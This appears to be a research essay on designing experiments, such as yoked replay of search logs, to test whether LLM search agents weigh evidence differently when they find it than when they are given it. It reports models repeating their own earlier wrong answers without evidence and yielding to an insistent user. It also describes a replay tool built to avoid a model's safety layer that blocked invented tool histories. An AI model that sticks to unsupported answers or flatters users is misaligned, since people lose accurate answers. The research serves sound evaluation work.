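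An agent's earlier answer can affect how it responds to new advice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview without leaving the models any memory of their first judgement, which is impossible with people. The models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and were then reluctant to change it. Yet they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it, in a way that doesn't fit Bayes' rule.

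These two tendencies have opposite effects, and which is stronger probably depends on what the model reads next. But both concern an answer the model gave, and a model could defend its own answers while treating a document the same way regardless of who found it.

### An old mistake and a page of evidence

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether models keep their own wrong answers when shown the correct ones. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Four open models first answered from memory. When a model was wrong, the researchers started a new conversation, inserted the wrong answer as the model's earlier reply, and supplied passages that contained the correct answer. For comparison, they gave the model the same passages without the old answer. In a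 third version, a user claimed to be certain of the old answer and asked the model to confirm it.

The table shows how the old answer changed accuracy, and how often the models repeated it despite the passages.

| Model | Own confident answer: change in accuracy | Repeated it | Insistent user: change in accuracy | Repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 points | 2.1% | −3.5 points | 1.1% |
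| Gemma 4 | −1.1 points | 0.6% | −2.4 points | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 points | 3.0% | −12.6 points | 4.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 points | 27.5% | −32.9 points | 49.1% |

When the prompt contained good evidence, three of the four models almost always gave up their own mistake, but Nemotron often kept it. gpt-oss also became less accurate when the user insisted, but more often because it declined to answer than because it gave in.

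The old answer had much more influence when the passages were on topic but didn't contain the correct answer. Gemma declined to answer 383 of these questions when it couldn't see its earlier answer. When the researchers showed it that answer, stated confidently, Gemma repeated it in 160 of the 383 cases. This is worse than a failure to update, because Gemma had originally answered from memory and the conversation contained no new reason to believe the answer. Seeing it again was apparently enough to make Gemma give a wrong answer instead of declining.

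That still doesn't show that Gemma trusted the answer because it was its own. Any confident claim in the conversation might have had the same effect. Pagadala and colleagues came closest to separating these explanations. In their test with search tools, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron saw the same tentative sentence as either their own earlier message or the user's. On average, the sentence's source made no difference to how often they repeated the wrong answer, with a margin of error of 6 points either way. Qwen3.5 repeated the answer 7 points more often when the sentence came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often. Like Xiao and Yu's comparison, this provides no evidence that models in general favour their own work, though individual models may differ.

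### When the agent has to find the correction

In the same study, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron also had to look for the evidence themselves, with up to 20 rounds of searching and reading. In a set of 100 questions, showing each model its old wrong answer raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

In the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the mistake, the agent's searches never returned a page that the benchmark lists as containing the answer. In eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs, the searches did return such a page, but the agent opened one in only three. So the agents usually kept the mistake without reading the page that would have corrected it, though they could have got some of the evidence from other documents or the previews.

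The old answer doesn't seem to have caused this by redirecting the search, at least for Qwen3.5. The pages Qwen3.5 found with and without the old answer differed about as much as the pages from two ordinary runs on the same question. Those two ordinary runs had accuracies of 29% and 25%, so an agent's results can vary this much even when nothing has been changed.

Pagadala and colleagues then intervened at different points in the search, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one version, they put a page with the answer at the top of the first results page. Every agent could see it listed, but they opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 points for Nemotron, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. In another version, they put the decisive passages directly into the agent's instructions before it began. This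 raised accuracy by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 points for Nemotron compared with an ordinary search.

Agents thus did much better when they were given the evidence than when they had to find it. But most of the agents that searched alone never opened a decisive source, so the gap reflects a difference in what they read. It doesn't show that they would have distrusted the same passages if they had found them themselves.

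A further comparison tests whether having a search tool makes models worse at using evidence they are given. Without any tools, each model answered 89% of these questions correctly from the decisive passages. With the same passages and a search tool, Qwen3.5 was correct in 44 of 50 runs (88%), about the same as without it, but Nemotron was correct in only 21 of 52 (40%).

Nemotron hadn't necessarily rejected the evidence. In 19 runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer. Of the 26 answers the scoring program could read, 21 were correct. The program couldn't read some other correct answers because the model had put the answer line in bold.

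The placement of the passages may explain part of Nemotron's problem. They were in the system message, which holds standing instructions, in the runs with tools, and in a user message in the runs without tools. When the researchers moved the passages to the system message in a smaller test without tools, Nemotron's score fell from 31 to 24 out of 36. The real drop was probably smaller, because six of the twelve answers marked wrong after the move were correct numbers with a unit or description added, such as "115 students".

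## How can an experiment separate choosing evidence from being changed by it?

An experiment can compare agents that search freely with agents given documents picked by an experimenter. Adding a yoked replay, in which an agent that did not search receives the documents a searching agent found, shows how much of the difference comes from finding the documents and how much from their content.

Suppose all the agents rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. The average is 80 after free search, 76 when agents receive the documents that the free searchers chose, and 62 when they receive the experimenter's set. The difference between free search and the assigned set then splits into two parts:

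free search − assigned set = (chosen documents found − chosen documents given) + (chosen documents given − assigned documents given)

80 − 62 = (80 − 76) + (76 − 62)

18 = 4 + 14

The two differences always add up to the total because the middle figure, 76, cancels out. Finding the documents accounts for 4 points, since both groups in that comparison read the same text. The other 14 points come from everything about the documents themselves, including which side they take, how many there are, how long they are and what order they come in. Xiao and Yu used the same arithmetic for agents on a dead end, taking the middle figure from a neutral history of equal length.

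The 14 points depend heavily on which documents the experimenter assigned. A set that strongly opposes the claim would make the content effect large even if the agent had searched well. Assigning a random draw from the documents on the agent's own results pages is more informative, because it shows how much the agent's choice of what to open mattered. Assigning every relevant document in the collection shows how far the agent's sample differs from the full set.

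### Does finding have the same effect on every set?

No agent in the three groups found the assigned documents for itself. A fourth group can add that condition through a steered search, in which the agents write their own queries but the tool returns only documents from the assigned set.

| | Agents found the documents | Agents received the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the free searchers chose | 80 | 76 |
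| Assigned set | ? | 62 |

Suppose the agents' average rating was 68 before they read anything. If the missing figure is 66, finding the documents adds 4 points to the rating, whichever set the agents read. In that case, searching seems to make agents more inclined to agree with the claim, whatever the documents say.

If the missing figure is 59, the chosen documents raised ratings by 8 points when agents received them and by 12 when agents found them. The assigned documents lowered ratings by 6 points when agents received them and by 9 when agents found them. Finding a document therefore increased its effect by half in both cases, as one would expect if agents trust what they find more than what they are given.

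Statisticians call the difference between the two effects of finding an interaction. It is 0 in the example with 66 and 7 (4 minus −3) in the example with 59. An experimenter with only three groups would report a 4-point effect of finding in both examples and miss that the causes differ. Averaging the effects over the two sets could also mislead, since 4 and −3 average to 0.5, which looks like almost no effect.

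If an experimenter steers a search by choosing its results, and those results don't fit the agent's queries, the agent may search again, stop early or open only some of them. The experimenter should therefore pick documents that could plausibly appear for the question, record which ones each steered agent reads, and give exactly those documents to the agents that don't search.

### Yoked replay in human learning

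Psychologists have long used this kind of matching to study whether people learn better when they control what they see. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) describes the procedure and cites a 1962 study by Janellen Huttenlocher as an early example. One person chooses what to look at, and the experimenter records the choices. A second person, the yoked learner, then sees the same items in the same order without choosing them.

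MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, ran such an experiment online. Participants had to learn which of two television channels an antenna received. The antennas varied in size and angle, and in the easier version only one of these determined the channel. Active learners designed 32 antennas over two rounds and saw the channel for each. Yoked learners saw antennas an active learner had designed, and another group saw randomly generated ones. After each round, everyone classified 32 new antennas.

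The yoked learners classified antennas less accurately than the active learners, although both had seen the same examples. MacDonald and Frank were replicating an experiment from Markant and Gureckis's *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014). In the harder version, where the channel depended on both size and angle, active learners had an advantage in the replication but not in the original.

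There are two main explanations for why choosing helps. Markant and Gureckis suggested in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* that people who choose are more engaged and so consider more hypotheses. Later, in their 2014 paper, they instead emphasise that people choose examples to test their own hypotheses. Someone who suspects that size matters might design two antennas with the same angle and different sizes. The result is informative for that person, but a yoked learner who suspects that angle matters learns little from it.

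A yoked comparison between two people mixes the effect of choosing evidence with the effect of reading evidence selected to test somebody else's ideas. Gureckis and Markant also warn that yoked learners may find the lack of control distracting, and may be slower to attend to each new item because they don't know what is coming.

### Yoked replay with a search agent

An experimenter can avoid the mismatch of ideas by copying the agent before it searches. A full yoked replay would work as follows:

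1. Give the agent the question and save its exact state, which consists of the model version, its settings, its instructions and the conversation so far.
2. Let one copy search freely, and log every results page and every opened document in order.
3. Start a second copy from the saved state. Replace its search tool with one that takes no query and returns the next item in the log each time the copy calls it.
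4. When the log runs out, ask both copies for their answers in the same words.
5. Repeat this several times for each question, because a model's output varies from run to run.

Geng and colleagues, Pagadala and colleagues, and Xiao and Yu all compared searching with receiving evidence, but none of them replayed an agent's chosen documents to a copy of that agent. In one of Xiao and Yu's conditions, the prompt contains all the evidence. They describe this as a reference condition with different evidence available, not as a matched test. They could probably add a replay with little extra work, because their search tool always returns the same results for the same query.

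A language model's only memory of having searched is the text in its context window. If a second copy of the agent received the first copy's complete transcript, including its queries and any notes it wrote between documents, both copies would be in the same state, and their answers would differ only by random variation. So if finding the documents has an effect, it must come from something in the transcript that the replay leaves out.

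An experimenter can restore the queries and the notes one at a time. Suppose the average rating is 76 when the copies receive only the results pages and documents, 77 when they also receive the original queries, and 80 when they receive the notes as well. The queries then account for 1 of the 4 points and the notes for 3. The split could change if the experimenter restored the notes first, so both orders are worth trying. Outside researchers may be able to do this fully only with open models, because some companies hide part of a model's reasoning. Nobody can do it with people, because one person's memory of a search can't be given to another.

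Copying the agent also lets an experimenter track how its beliefs change during a search without the questions affecting its later behavior. A model that has just written "70%" may then search or answer differently. To avoid this, the experimenter can copy the agent after each document, ask the copy for a probability and discard the copy, while the original continues without having seen the question.

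Comparing exact copies of an agent can still mislead if the agent stops searching once its confidence is high enough. By chance, some runs will interpret a page as decisive and stop there with a high rating. A second copy that reads the same page won't share that chance interpretation, so its rating will be lower on average. Free search would then look more persuasive even if finding the page, rather than being given it, had no effect. One way to check for this is to have some agents read a fixed number of documents, so that their confidence can't affect when they stop.

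### Estimating the effect on those who would choose a text

Yoked replay holds the documents fixed and varies whether the agent found them itself. A related design from political science tests whether a text has a different effect on people who would choose to read it than on people who wouldn't. This matters because an experiment that assigns everyone a news story measures its average effect across both groups, but outside the laboratory the story mostly reaches people who want to read it.

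Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed adding a group that chooses for itself to the usual random assignment. With two texts, T and C, the experimenter randomly divides participants into three groups. One must read T, another must read C, and the third may pick either. Leeper (2016), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, gives formulas equivalent to these:

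effect of T among those who would choose it = (free-choice mean − assigned-C mean) ÷ share choosing T

effect of T among the rest = (assigned-T mean − free-choice mean) ÷ share choosing C

In both cases, the effect is the difference that reading T makes compared with reading C. The formulas work because random assignment gives the groups about the same share of people with each preference. For example, people who prefer C read C in both the free-choice group and the group assigned C, so their results cancel out when the two groups are compared. The remaining difference comes from people who prefer T, who read T in the free-choice group and C in the assigned group. Dividing that difference by their share of the group gives the average effect for people who prefer T.

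Suppose 75% of the free-choice group choose T, and the average ratings are 70 for those assigned T, 64 for the free-choice group, and 58 for those assigned C.

- Among those who would choose T, the effect is (64 − 58) ÷ 0.75 = 8 points.
- Among the rest, it is (70 − 64) ÷ 0.25 = 24 points.

The average effect is 12 points (70 − 58), which is also the weighted average of the two groups' effects (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 24). Someone who knew only the average would overestimate the effect on the people most likely to read the text and underestimate it for everyone else.

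Leeper applied the method to 879 Americans, who read a short argument for or against requiring electricity companies to use renewable energy. Both texts presented nearly the same facts in different language. He found that the average effect hid differences between people inclined to choose different arguments. He also varied how relevant the policy seemed. Among participants given a choice, 75% picked the supportive text when they read that a law would take effect immediately and influence their bills, compared with 63% when they read that the proposal probably wouldn't affect them. A person's inclination to choose a particular argument therefore depends partly on circumstances.

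Dividing by a share also magnifies random error, so the estimates can be imprecise. In the example, dividing by 0.25 makes any error in the difference between the group assigned T and the free-choice group four times as large. A software guide, *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, reanalyses data from the 2011 study, which measured how warmly Democrats and Republicans felt towards Barack Obama and John McCain. The guide reports eight effects for people inclined or disinclined to choose the treatment, and none differs detectably from zero. Their standard errors range from 5 to 13 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for the average effects.

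### What if choosing itself has an effect?

The formulas assume that a text has the same effect whether someone chose it or received it. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, call this the assumption of no design effect. In the example above, suppose that T raises everybody's rating by 12 points compared with C, and that choosing either text for oneself lowers the rating by 3 points. The mean for text C is 58 and 75% of the free-choice group pick T, so the free-choice mean would be 67 without the effect of choosing and is 64 with it. The formulas then give 8 and 24, as before, although the text's true effect is 12 points for both kinds of people.

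A yoked replay, in which copies are given the freely chosen texts, can distinguish these two explanations, but the choice-and-assignment data alone can't. If the copies average 67, choosing lowered the ratings by 3 points. If they average 64, choosing made no difference on average. Using the replay mean instead of the free-choice mean in the formulas also removes their dependence on the assumption.

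A small study shows why comparing people who chose a source with people assigned the same one isn't enough. In *Information Choice and Motivated Beliefs* (Kwon, Murdock and Vautrey, 2019), 135 participants answered questions from an intelligence test and estimated their chance of having ranked above a certain level. They then received yes-or-no hints, some of them false, from a source that leaned towards good news or bad news. Some participants chose which way it leaned, and the rest had no choice.

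Participants who chose the source that leaned towards bad news weighted a "no" from it at 0.69, where Bayes' rule requires 1. Those assigned the same source weighted a "no" at 1.09. Choosing the source may have made its bad news easier to dismiss. But only about 32 people chose it, and they may have differed from those assigned it at random. Kwon and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

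### More than two options

The subtraction works only when participants choose between two texts. With three, the free-choice group contains three groups of people who each chose a different text, so comparing it with people assigned one text leaves two unknown effects that the subtraction can't separate.

To separate choosing evidence from being changed by it, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, first asked all 7,298 participants which of three sources they would choose. The sources were Fox News, which leans right, MSNBC, which leans left, and the Food Network. After some unrelated questions and distraction tasks, they randomly divided participants into two groups. One group read an article from a randomly assigned source, and the other group chose their own source. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical except that one opposed legalising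 marijuana and the other supported it.

In the free-choice group, people who preferred and read Fox were 16 points more conservative on marijuana, on a 100-point scale, than people who preferred and read MSNBC. The experiment assigned articles at random to another group to measure the effect of reading a single article. In that group, reading Fox instead of MSNBC made people who preferred Fox about 3.5 points more conservative and those who preferred the Food Network about 4 points more conservative. The effect on people who preferred MSNBC was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the 16-point gap therefore probably reflects opinions people held before they read anything.

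These estimates rely on what people said they would choose, which doesn't always match what they do choose. To work out how far this mismatch could distort the results, Knox and colleagues set a limit on how much average opinions after reading an article could differ between people who state the same preference but would actually choose differently. They then calculate the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data and that limit. Raising the limit until this range includes zero shows how large the difference would have to be for the data to be consistent with no effect.

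### Using the design with agents

With agents, the experimenter doesn't need to rely on stated preferences. One copy can choose what to read, and another copy from the same saved state can read whatever the experimenter assigns. The unrelated questions and distraction tasks are unnecessary because the second copy never stated a preference.

*When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) criticises choice designs for treating preference as all or nothing, when some people want to read a text much more than others. It measures preference on a continuous scale by asking people how much they would need to be paid to watch an advertisement. With an agent, the experimenter can instead run the choice many times from the same state. If the agent opens a document in 60 of 100 runs, the document's choice rate is 60%. The experimenter can then check whether documents with higher choice rates change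 the agent's beliefs more.

Srinivasan's other criticism also applies to agents. The results of a choice design depend on which alternative is offered, because a more attractive alternative changes which runs end up in each group. An agent might open a government report in 90% of runs when the other result is a forum post, and in 40% when it is a newspaper article. The experimenter should therefore repeat the choice with several alternatives.

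The formulas also mean something different when the subjects are copies of an agent made from one saved state. Among people, effects of 8 and 24 points suggest that those who would choose the text differ from those who wouldn't. Identical copies differ only in how their random choices turn out, so the text should have the same average effect on copies that would choose it and copies that wouldn't. If an experimenter obtained effects of 8 and 24 points from copies of one agent, those effects would suggest that the act of choosing had lowered the ratings by 3 points. To learn whether the text has a different effect on agents that are inclined to read it, the experimenter has to compare different questions, models or starting beliefs.

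### Neutral reading and repeated questions

The experiment needs a control group of agents that answer the question twice without reading anything in between, which Geng and colleagues left out. Other agents should read a neutral text as long as the evidence, because length alone can change a model's behavior, as it did for Qwen3-Next in the dead-end experiment.

Comparing evidence only with neutral text can also mislead when agents start on different sides. If a balanced report moves one agent from 20% to 40% and another from 80% to 60%, the average change is zero, although both moved by 20 points. Vilfort and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, analyse a related problem in economics, where researchers use information to change people's beliefs and then estimate how those beliefs affect their actions. They show that some methods that compare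 informed and uninformed people can give part of the sample a negative weight, so those people's responses count in the wrong direction. When they reanalysed one study with methods that avoid this, the estimates for three outcomes shrank to between one third and two thirds of their original size.

An experimenter can reduce this problem by also comparing two groups that receive different evidence, such as an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast. Whatever probability an agent starts with, its final probability should be higher after the optimistic forecast than after the pessimistic one. It also helps to count a change as positive when it goes in the direction the evidence supports.

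### Snippets, refusals and missing runs

A log of opened documents leaves out the snippets an agent reads on results pages, which can give away the answer. The experimenter should replay the results pages too, so that the second copy gets the same evidence as the first. The experimenter could also question a throwaway copy just after it sees each results page, to measure how much the snippets alone change its belief.

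An experimenter could replay the search by inserting it into the second copy's conversation as if it had already happened, but some systems block invented histories. The safety layer of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, blocked the tool histories that Xiao and Yu had written, so they couldn't run that part of their dead-end experiment on it. The replay tool described above avoids this problem because the copy actually calls the tool and the tool returns the log entries.

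Runs can also fail because the model refuses, stops partway or exceeds a limit. These failures are especially harmful if they are more common in one condition than in another. When the wrong document came first in Xiao and Yu's order experiment, Fable 5 produced usable results in 160 of 200 runs. Its true error rate could lie anywhere in a range of 20 percentage points, depending on how it would have answered in the other 40. The measured effect of document order was only 9.6 points, so Xiao and Yu conclude that even its direction is uncertain. Experimenters should report all planned runs and show how the result would change if the missing answers were all right or all wrong.

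### Graders

Most experiments of this size use another language model to grade the answers. Suppose the grader misclassifies 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A true difference of 20 points between two conditions will then appear as 16, because the errors bring the two measured rates closer together. A grader that makes more mistakes in one condition can create a difference where none exists. This could happen if agents that search freely write longer answers that discuss several candidates.

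Xiao and Yu used a grader from a different company from the model under test, along with a simple program that looked for the candidates' names. A second grader decided when the two disagreed or when the first grader reported that the agent hadn't chosen. Their measure of wrong answers counted any answer that was graded incorrect and contained the wrong candidate's full name, so an answer that only mentioned the name could count as choosing it. They checked a sample to see how much this mattered. Asking for the final answer in a fixed format would avoid much of the problem, and removing any mention of searching would keep the grader from knowing which condition an answer came from.

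### Invented worlds or real pages?

Invented worlds give the experimenter the most control over what agents know and read. But Xiao and Yu's documents have a median length of 17 or 18 words, while a web page can contain reasons, qualifications, irrelevant details and a familiar publisher's name. Agents also have no earlier opinions about invented people, so these worlds are poorly suited to testing how agents treat evidence against their existing views.

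Real pages provide all of this, but they can change between the search and the replay, and it is harder to say how strongly each one supports a claim. Saving every page beforehand solves the problem of changing pages. To measure support, human raters could rate the pages without knowing which agents chose them. Because the two kinds of material have different weaknesses, a good experiment would use both and report the results separately.

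### A protocol

A laboratory could combine these parts in one experiment with six conditions. All agents start from the same saved state for each question.

| Condition | Who determines the documents | How the agent gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Free search | The agent | Its own queries and choices |
| Replay of free search | The free-search copy | A tool that returns the next item |
| Steered search | The experimenter | Its own queries, answered only from the assigned set |
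| Replay of steered search | The steered copy, within the assigned set | A tool that returns the next item |
| Neutral text | The experimenter | A tool that returns the next item |
| No reading | Nobody | The agent answers the question again |

The procedure would be:

1. Write 400 questions about invented worlds and 400 about real topics, with a fixed collection of documents for each. Include questions on which the model starts out confident, unsure and wrong.
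2. Before any reading, ask several discarded copies for a probability and average their replies.
3. Run every condition five times per question. In half of the questions, let the free and steered searchers stop when they like. In the other half, require them to open six documents. The replays follow the log in both cases.
4. After the last document, make three copies of each agent. Ask one for a probability, another for an answer in a fixed format, and the third to take an action that depends on the claim.
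5. Compare free search with its replay to measure the effect of finding, and compare the two replays to measure the effect of content. Then compare the steered search with its own replay and calculate the interaction.
6. Repeat the main comparison with the queries restored to the replay, then with the agent's notes restored, and then with both.

The number of questions needed depends on the precision required. If the difference between free search and its replay has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, about 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. With 400 questions, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way, narrow enough to make a result near zero informative. The margin for the interaction would be about 2.8 points if the two effects of finding vary equally and independently. A pilot should check the assumed standard deviation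 before the main experiment. Running each question more often reduces random variation in its result but can't replace more questions, because five runs on one question reveal little about how the agent handles others.

The laboratory should publish the main comparisons it plans to make and its rules for excluding runs before it starts. It should also test the equipment by giving copies of the agents a few complete transcripts, including every query and note. The copies should answer like the original agents, apart from random variation. If they don't, the saved state is incomplete or the replay has changed something, and the laboratory should fix the problem before interpreting any other difference.
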